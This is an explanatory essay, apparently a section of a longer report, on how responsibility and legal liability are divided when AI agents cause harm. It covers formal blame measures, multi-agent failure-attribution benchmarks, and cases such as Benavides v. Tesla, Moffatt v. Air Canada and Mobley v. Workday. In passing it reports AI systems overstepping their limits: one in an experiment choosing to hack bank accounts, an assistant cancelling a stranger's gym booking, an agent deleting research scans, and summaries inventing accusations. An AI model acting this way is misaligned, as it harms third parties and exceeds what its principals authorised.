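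The number of parts in a system may also affect how observers assign blame. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the AI that chose to hack bank accounts consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. The user gave the same innocent instruction as before, and the only change in the story was that it described the software as two parts, but the user's blame score was 28 instead of 50. The two scores come from separate groups of participants, so the comparison is not perfect.

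Widder and Nafus suggest starting from the relationships an engineer actually has with the people before and after them in the chain, and with people outside it, rather than expecting every engineer to foresee everything that might happen to a module. The programmers of an agent, for example, could ask the model's developer whether the model will cancel other people's bookings, and tell whoever deploys the agent what they learned.

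## Criteria and calculations for dividing responsibility

Knowing who contributed to a harm does not show how much responsibility each of them bears. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes this point about Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it began to post racist and misogynistic comments. Developers, designers, the company and the users who talked to Tay all played a part. One analysis blamed mainly the people who built and released it, but the article questions whether the users were so much less responsible. Defending either view requires a criterion for why one party's share is larger than another's.

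Suppose an accountancy firm sets up an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, and the treasurer of a small charity asks the agent to pay the month's invoices. One invoice is a forgery, and the charity loses $40,000. Two checks should have stopped the payment. The first, a fraud detector that the developer had built into the software, missed the forgery. The second required the firm to keep a correct list of suppliers' bank accounts and the treasurer to compare each invoice with that list. The firm had changed the list after an email from the forger, without calling the supplier, and the treasurer approved the payment without looking at the list.

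### Grounds for a larger share

A party might deserve a larger share of the responsibility because it had more control over what happened, could more easily foresee the harm, gained more from the activity, had a role that carried special duties, or was better able to prevent or repair the damage.

| Party | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Role | Ability to prevent or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
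| Developer | Designed the detector and chose its training data | Could measure how many forgeries it missed | Sells the software | Offered protection against fraud | Can improve the detector for every customer |
| Deployer (the firm) | Kept the list and set the agent's payment limit | Should know that criminals send false changes of account | Charges clients and saves staff time | Owes clients professional care | Could have rung the supplier, and can compensate the charity |
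| User (the treasurer) | Approved the payment | Knew that the list was there to catch mistakes | Saves an evening's work | Looks after the charity's money | Could have checked the list, and can alert the bank |
| Data supplier | Collected and labelled the invoices, but did not decide how to use them | Could find wrong labels by checking a sample | Earned a fee for the data | Depends on what it promised about accuracy | Can correct the labels and warn buyers |
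| Software | Sent the payment, within settings that people chose | Can estimate the risk of fraud, if people build it to | None | Has only the tasks that people give it | Can hold a payment, but cannot repay one |

Control and foreseeability matter most for blame, which usually requires both control and knowledge. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which maps the people and organisations involved in a fatal collision at sea, suggests that a few of them might bear more responsibility because they had more control.

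Benefit is a better reason to make a company pay for losses than to blame it. A company can profit from a product and still take every care, but a developer or deployer that charges for a service can build the expected losses into its price. A person's role affects how much care others can demand of them. An accountant should know about forged requests to change account details, while a volunteer treasurer may never have heard of them. The ability to repair matters mainly for deciding who should correct the fault afterwards, since the developer would be the only party able to fix the detector even if it had done nothing wrong.

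The charity case therefore has no single correct division, because people may be dividing blame, costs or future duties. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* recommends distributing each kind of accountability separately. After an unlawful attack, for example, the company that designed the weapon might compensate the victims, while the commander who deployed it might lose the chance of promotion. In the charity case, the firm might repay the money, the developer might have to improve its detector, and the treasurer might have to explain the approval to the trustees. If the software were assigned a share of the $40,000, nobody would repay that share to the charity.

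### What a share for "data" means

Suppose the detector missed the forgery because many forged invoices in its training data were labelled "genuine". If an investigator traces a fifth of the fault to the data, that fifth has to go to the people who collected, labelled, selected or documented the invoices, because the charity cannot question a dataset or ask it for money.

Different groups may have collected the invoices, labelled them, selected the collection for use and documented it. The collectors may have gathered invoices only from large companies, although small charities would rely on the resulting system. The labellers may have had ten seconds for each invoice and no way to ring the supplier who issued it, in which case the manager who set that pace had more control over the errors than they did. The developer's engineers selected the collection and could have checked a few hundred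 labels before using it. Whoever wrote the documentation should have said that nobody had verified the labels. If they did, much of the data supplier's share of the responsibility passes to the developer, who used the labels anyway.

Some people supply data without knowing it. The businesses that sent the original invoices had no control over the detector and no reason to expect that their bills would help train one. Their share of responsibility is close to zero on every ground in the table. Tay's users are a harder case. Their messages affected what it wrote, and some of them could see the effect, but they did not decide to release a chatbot that strangers could influence this way.

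Tracing data back to people does not always identify someone who did wrong. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, discuss a lender whose algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants although it uses no criterion related to race. A regulator finds that the lender neither foresaw this nor was negligent. They conclude that the lender is accountable for the outcome but not to blame for it. If the cause were decades of old lending decisions, the loan officers who made them might be retired, but the lender would still have chosen to train on those decisions and could stop doing so.

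### Holding every contributor responsible

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harm that arises from actions which are each morally neutral. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) connects the argument to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder does nothing wrong by adding one more cow to a shared pasture, but together they ruin it. Because there are no bad intentions to find in such cases, Floridi proposes to assign full moral responsibility by default to everyone in the network who helped cause the outcome, whatever they intended. The default can be overridden if there is reason to do so.

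The proposal combines strict liability with two technical ideas, back propagation and common knowledge. Back propagation trains a neural network by sending an error back through the connections that contributed to it and adjusting each one. Common knowledge is what everyone in a group knows, and knows that the others know. If all the contributors knew in advance that they would answer for the result, they would have a reason to check one another's work. Before relying on the detector, the accountancy firm might have asked how many forgeries it missed.

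An obvious objection is that this is unfair, because a labeller who followed instructions would bear the same full responsibility as the firm that relied on an email to change a bank account. Floridi can reply that this responsibility is faultless and does not imply blame. In a passage that *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms* quotes, Floridi asks who is "causally accountable" for an outcome, not who is "fairly commendable or punishable" for it. That reply justifies modest duties, such as answering an inquiry's questions or correcting the labels, but not costs, because charging the labeller $40,000 would be unjust whatever the charge was called.

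Floridi could excuse the labeller by overriding the default. The reasons would presumably be that the labeller had little control and could not foresee the theft, so the ordinary criteria would still apply, as excuses. The proposal's main effect is to make contributors show why they should be excused, instead of making the charity prove that each was at fault. It does not divide responsibility, since every contributor without an excuse is fully responsible.

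### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Computer scientists have tried to measure contributions more finely. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them could, but it would be strange to conclude that no vote helped. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other things would have had to be different before the outcome depended on a given voter. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have had to vote the other way. If k is the smallest such number, then

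degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Each voter who supported the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 election. Anyone who did not help to cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

In the charity case, the money is lost if the developer's detector fails and either the firm or the treasurer fails to do their part of the second check. All three failed. A working detector would have saved the money by itself, so k is 0 for the developer and its degree of responsibility is 1. A correct list from the firm would not have saved the money by itself, because the treasurer did not look at the list. If the treasurer had looked, the outcome would have depended on the list, so k is 1 for the firm and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the treasurer 1/2.

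These numbers add up to 2 rather than 1 because each measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, and an outcome can depend on several parties at once. In the 6–5 election, the six supporters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6.

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what people knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. To calculate a person's degree of blame, one lists the situations the person considered possible before acting, multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation by that situation's probability, and adds up the results.

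Suppose the treasurer thought there was a 1% chance that the invoice was forged, would get past the detector and would not match the list. The treasurer's degree of responsibility in that situation would be 1. Suppose the treasurer also saw a 1% chance of a second situation, in which the list was wrong as well and the degree of responsibility would be 1/2. The treasurer expected no loss in all other cases, so the degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.015. If the bank had warned the charity about a wave of forged invoices that week, the treasurer should perhaps have put each chance at 20%, which would raise the degree of blame to 0.3.

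Chockler and Halpern leave open which probabilities to use. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is calculated from what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. A court or an inquiry still has to choose between these two calculations.

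### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, which economists devised to divide the gains from working together, gives shares that add up to one. A party's Shapley value is its marginal contribution, the difference it makes when it joins those already there, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. In the charity case, a party "joins" by failing to do its part, and it contributes 1 if its failure completes the harm and 0 otherwise.

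| Order of the failures | Whose failure completes the harm |
|---|---|
| Developer, firm, treasurer | Firm |
| Developer, treasurer, firm | Treasurer |
| Firm, developer, treasurer | Developer |
| Treasurer, developer, firm | Developer |
| Firm, treasurer, developer | Developer |
| Treasurer, firm, developer | Developer |

The developer's failure completes the harm in four of the six orders, so the developer's share is 2/3. The firm's and the treasurer's failures each complete it in one order, so each has a share of 1/6. The shares must add up to one because exactly one failure completes the harm in every order.

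Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this method to divide a group's blame among its members, and show that it is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. That makes it a principled way to split a total, but the total is still not an amount of money owed. Both measures rank the developer first, but its number is twice the firm's on one and four times the firm's on the other. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that such a number may have no meaning of its own and still rank causes by their relevance. A share of 2/3 therefore does not justify charging the developer two-thirds of the $40,000, and courts that divide fault by percentage do so on other grounds.

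### What the calculations leave out

The calculation so far has left out the forger. Without the forged invoice there would have been no loss, so the forger's degree of responsibility is 1, the same as the developer's. With four parties there are 24 possible orders, and the Shapley shares become 5/12 each for the forger and the developer and 1/12 each for the firm and the treasurer. A thief therefore gets the same share as a company whose detector missed one invoice. Adding the forger also reduces the developer's share from 2/3 to 5/12, although the developer did nothing different, because the shares depend on which parties the investigator includes.

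Chockler and Halpern's two measures deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so neither measures what people deserve. If the developer could have caught this forgery only by making the detector block half of all genuine payments, most people would judge the developer less harshly, but its degree of responsibility would still be 1. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework with nine factors: causality, role, knowledge, objective foreseeability, capability, intent, desire, autonomy and character. The degree of responsibility and the Shapley calculation above use only causality, and the degree of blame adds knowledge. The same paper warns that Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributed more to a shared task, which would penalize an employee who did most of the work.

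The measures are more useful for preventing harm. Chockler and Halpern suggest looking for components with a high degree of responsibility, because a system that depends on any one component is fragile. Suppose a forged invoice arrives next month, the detector stops it, and the list is still wrong. The detector's degree of responsibility for saving the money is then 1, which means the firm has no working second check.

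### Records that make tracing possible

All these calculations depend on knowing in detail what happened. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. If an investigator knows only that both threw, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the investigator also knows that Suzy's rock arrived first and broke the bottle, Billy's falls to 0. With software, investigators can usually learn the order of events only if somebody arranged to record it.

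Such records are hardest to assemble when agents from different companies work together. In a 2026 article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes a coordinating agent that divides a request into subtasks and picks other companies' agents to do them. No person chose that combination, and the deployer may not know which agents took part. Srinivasan proposes that the system should log at every handoff which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it.

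Even a complete log of an agent's actions is of little use without a reliable identifier that connects the agent to a company. An investigator also needs to know what each agent had permission to do, who gave the permission and when it expired. In the case of the unwanted shirt, the retailer could see a valid token but not the instruction to only look. In the charity case, a record of permissions would show whether the firm had authorised the agent to pay new accounts without a second approval.

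Some of the necessary technology exists. NIST, the US standards agency, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, and the OpenTelemetry project has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool use. Srinivasan argues that the missing element is a legal requirement to use such technology.

Chopra and Singh add that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A patient can hold a hospital to account for leaked records even if nobody can trace the attacker. And if Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her in an unlogged conversation, the logs lead only to Bob, although Alice should answer too. Good records help more with dividing responsibility among several parties than with establishing that a particular organisation owes an explanation.

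### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Even complete logs can be too long for people to read, so researchers are trying to automate the search for the error that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts at tasks by 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts spent 84 hours in total deciding which agent made the decisive error in each attempt and at which step. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If an attempt contained several decisive errors, the researchers counted the earliest as the cause.

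Researchers have since tried different kinds of evidence and methods. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 failures with fuller records, which include each agent's instructions and context as well as its output. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result and selects the steps connected to it by handoffs or by repeated details such as a number. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program to compare the steps within a failed attempt and pick the one most likely to have caused the failure.

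| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | Their own, with full records and the chance to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026 | 1,140 longer attempts, averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
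| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | Attempts into which researchers had inserted an error | 85.1% | 88.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, November 2026 | Chen and colleagues' natural failures | – | 27.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, while Zhang and colleagues averaged results with and without it. Still, accuracy on Who&When has clearly improved since 2025, but it remains much lower on long attempts. Luo and colleagues used two smaller models to test long attempts, so the strongest current models may do better. Finding the approximate step is easier than finding the exact one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of failed software engineering tasks, but came within three steps in 48.7%.

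The high scores on inserted errors are weak evidence of how well the programs would do on real accidents. Duan and colleagues' program still found 86.75% of the inserted errors when the researchers hid the words that carried the content, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognize insertions. On types of agent software that it had not seen in training, it found 49.0% of the errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

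Fuller records make it considerably easier to find the cause of a failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and information about the system's setup, one method's accuracy in finding the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. Even good analysts may therefore be unable to explain an accident if the company has kept only its agents' outputs.

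Some failures have no single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts, asked to mark every step that contributed to a failure, disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another considers it reasonable to start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks steps by how many experts marked them. The benchmarks also follow different rules. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. The rule that Zhang and colleagues use attributes the failure to the first agent, while Chen and colleagues would attribute it to the second, because the attempt could still have succeeded until the checker failed. Their choice depends on the duties of the checker's role, so even this apparently technical search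 involves a judgment about what each agent should have done.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a log cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that error, and let the system run again.

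A system restored from a saved state may not behave as the original did. In one test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that they reproduced the original. The copies differed from it because the saved states left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

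### Burgess's promise-based model

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, traces responsibility without calculating each party's share. The method comes from Promise Theory, which defines an agent as anything that acts independently, including a person or a program. A promise is any signal of what an agent intends or is built to do. The basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Because the receiver of an offer can refuse it, Burgess holds the receiver responsible for accepting it, and calls this the Downstream Principle.

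Applying the principle to the charity's case shows several points where the payment could have stopped. The language model returned text recommending that the invoice be paid, but the text had no effect until the agent software acted on it. The bank's system then received the instruction and allowed it. Burgess places ultimate responsibility for an agent on its owner, and final responsibility for using the whole chain of services on the end user.

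The developers of the agent software cannot excuse themselves by pointing to the model's advice, because they decided what the software would do with it. The gym's booking system could also have been built to reject a request to cancel another customer's place.

The principle is less convincing as a way to divide blame, because someone can be able to refuse something without having a reason to. If the treasurer had checked the forged invoice against the list, the two would have matched, and the treasurer would still have been the last person to accept the payment. Burgess also writes that accepting a provider's terms and conditions transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs, while acknowledging that people often accept them with little thought. That transfer would turn many users into moral crumple zones.

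It is also hard to apply to victims. Hugging Face's servers received commands from OpenAI's agents and carried them out, so a literal reading would make Hugging Face responsible for letting the attackers in. Burgess has a separate term, "imposition", for attempts to obtain cooperation by force or trickery, but does not explain how an imposition changes the division of responsibility. The stranger who lost a place at the gym had not accepted anything from anyone.

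Burgess accepts that evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame, and expects investigators to reach a compromise more often than they find a single culprit. To decide whether the accountancy firm's policy of changing bank accounts by email was negligent, investigators would have to ask what the firm could have foreseen and how easily it could have phoned the supplier.

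## How civil law divides liability

To recover its $40,000, the charity would have to prove a claim against a specific defendant. Civil law, under which people sue for compensation, has four main kinds of claim, and the charity's chances differ under each.

### Four routes to compensation

In negligence, a claimant generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss. California's general rule, as restated in a legislative analysis of *AB 316* (2025), makes people responsible for injuries they cause to others through a lack of ordinary care.

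In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm of a kind the law covers. This is a form of strict liability because the claimant does not have to prove fault. However, US courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings some of these claims close to negligence.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In a contract claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant broke a promise and that the breach caused a loss. Usually only the parties to the contract can sue.

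| Route | Likeliest defendant for the charity | What the charity would rely on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The accountancy firm | The firm changed a supplier's bank account without phoning the supplier | The treasurer was careless too, which may reduce the compensation |
| Product liability | The developer | The fraud detector missed a forgery | These rules mostly cover injury and damaged property, not lost money |
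| Vicarious liability | The accountancy firm | An employee of the firm made the change | The charity must show that the employee was negligent |
| Contract | The accountancy firm | The firm promised to pay bills with professional care | The contract may cap what the firm owes |

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents, though it seems a natural model, because software is not an employee and the employer's liability depends on the employee having done something wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio deny that an AI can be negligent. A court could avoid that problem by asking whether a human assistant who did the same thing would have failed to take reasonable care. An assistant who took a stranger off the gym's waiting list probably would have. The court would still have to decide who counts as the employer, since Andrew gave the agent its task but Anthropic trained the model.

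### Percentage fault in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

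McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. In August 2025, a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of total damages of about $129 million, because Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only its own percentage.

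Other legal systems use joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from any one liable party. That party can then try to recover the others' shares. The choice of rule matters most when one party cannot pay. If a driver who owes $86 million has only $1 million, Florida's rule leaves the victims $85 million short, while joint and several liability would let them collect the rest from the manufacturer.

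The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In total, the verdict cost Tesla nearly six times its 33% share of the compensation.

The measures that Chockler, Halpern and others developed would not have produced the jury's percentages. If either an attentive driver or a better design would have prevented the crash, each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. The jury presumably also considered how careless each party was. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, jurors decided that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive. The criminal case after the Tempe crash dealt only with the operator's inattention. Dividing fault by percentage allowed the Miami jury to assign most of it to the driver and still hold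 Tesla liable.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In a brief summarised there, the Chamber argues that the verdict creates a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court multiplied only Tesla's share of the compensation.

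### The defence that the software acted alone

Tesla blamed a human driver. With an AI agent, a company might blame the software, and Air Canada came close to doing so over a much simpler system, the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

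Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia said that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted by the law firm Lerners). In February 2024, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada was itself negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports an award of $650.88.

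Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal held that it had "not proven a contractual defence" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). An airline that produced its terms might have done better on that point. Legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling shows how one tribunal dealt with the excuse, but it does not bind other courts.

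California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to developers, deployers and users.

AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. The same section lets a defendant raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. In the harder version of the hospital case, a careful developer's agent deleted research scans in a way that no test had uncovered. In California, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the agent had done this by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. If the jury agreed, the hospital would probably lose its negligence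 claim, so AB 316 does not close the responsibility gap.

The section also does not assign the AI's share of the fault to anyone else. Defendants can still present evidence that other people were at fault, so a California jury could shift that share to the victim or the user, as some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors did.

A regional court in Munich considered a related argument about authorship after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. On 28 May 2026, the court held Google directly liable. Vetrugno (2026) analyses the decision in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*.

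German courts had long treated search engines more leniently because they mostly point to what others have written. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court gave three reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews:

- They are written in their own words.
- They contain claims that appear in none of their sources.
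- If the law treated them like search results, victims of false statements by machines would have no remedy.

Google said its summaries are designed to reflect information already on the web. But a summary does not reflect its sources when it adds an accusation that none of them made. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the results themselves. A user who checked the facts might avoid being misled, but this would not help the publisher if other potential customers believed the summary.

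The court ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The interim order did not award the publishers compensation. Google told reporters that the decision was not final and, according to Security Management, planned to appeal.

### Workday and the employers that use it

Air Canada and Google ran the systems that gave the false information, but Workday sells software that other companies use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and received no offers. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday for discrimination.

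Workday argued that the federal laws it was sued under apply to employers, not software vendors. Those laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so an AI agent does not automatically count.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's case against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley's complaint alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their own work, deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the laws that distinguishes between delegating this work to a person and to an automated system. She did not treat the software as a legal person or a potentially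 liable party.

To test Workday's position, Lin had considered a vendor that secretly designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it do not know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor had planned it. This is a gap in legal liability, not a responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense, because the vendor is plainly to blame. Lin concluded that Congress had already closed the gap by making the law cover employers' agents.

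The 2024 order accepted Mobley's allegations as true for the purpose of deciding whether he could sue. Since then, the case has grown:

- In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the claim of age discrimination.
- On 6 March 2026, she held that applicants can sue under the federal age discrimination law over practices that disadvantage older people, even unintentionally. In a statement to HR Dive (2026), Workday denied the allegations and said that its AI tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability.
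- In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Workday could be directly liable under that law even if the employer using its software was not.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which it said could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

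Workday points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, since most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Testing this would require comparing how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the features. Workday's stronger objection is that an applicant whom the software never assessed has no claim about its assessment. Without good records, it may be impossible to identify those applicants.

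No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive changes what counts as a product and how a victim can prove that one was defective. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Member states had to adopt national laws implementing the directive by that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, but if an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system, the changed system counts as a new product.

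Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning. The Directive's recitals, which explain the rules but are not rules themselves, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

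The injured person can sue:

- the manufacturer, including a company that develops software or sells it under its own name
- the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model, that the manufacturer built in or allowed someone else to build in
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or a company that handles storage and delivery if there is neither
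- a distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, that does not identify a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of the victim asking

This list does not include the agent's user or a deployer that only configures the agent. A victim would need another legal basis, such as negligence, to sue them.

The Directive helps claimants most with proof. Suppose Ana, in Lisbon, asks an AI agent to tidy her cloud storage, and it permanently deletes her family photographs. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.

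The court presumes that the agent was defective if the developer does not comply, or if Ana shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. According to the recitals, breaking a safety rule includes failing to log a product's operation where the law requires logging.

Ana may still be unable to tell what went wrong after the developer hands over all its logs. If proving a defect, a causal link or both would be excessively difficult, the court must presume what she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that Ana had told the agent to delete everything older than a year.

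Even if the agent was defective, the developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge does not matter. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. It is unclear how courts will apply the defence to AI agents, because researchers know that agents behave unpredictably in general but may have no way to find a particular failure. Matthias and his critics disagree over a similar question about blame.

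The Directive uses joint and several liability. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a manufacturer owes, but the victim's own carelessness can. A crash like the one in Key Largo would therefore have a different result under these rules. If the car was defective, the manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation, because McGee was a third party and the victims had done nothing wrong. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from McGee under national law. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

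Its main limit is the kind of loss it covers. Only individual people can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes. It would not cover most of the harms discussed so far, even if they happened in the EU.

| Harm | Within the Directive? | Reason |
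|---|---|---|
| The AI agent books a family holiday for the wrong weekend | No | The family loses only money |
| The charity pays a forged invoice | No | The charity is an organisation, and it loses only money |
| The hospital's agent deletes research scans | No | The hospital is an organisation, and it uses the scans professionally |
| Andrew's assistant takes a stranger off a waiting list | No | Losing a place is not a listed kind of damage |
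| Software rejects a job applicant because of age | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| Ana's agent deletes her photographs | Yes | The data are private, but she may recover little if she can restore them free of charge |
| A self-driving car injures a pedestrian | Yes | The pedestrian suffers a physical injury |

Victims in the first five rows would have to use other laws, such as national rules on negligence, contract and discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*. The new help with proof is therefore unavailable for many of the mistakes that AI agents are most likely to make.

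### Whether developers should be strictly liable

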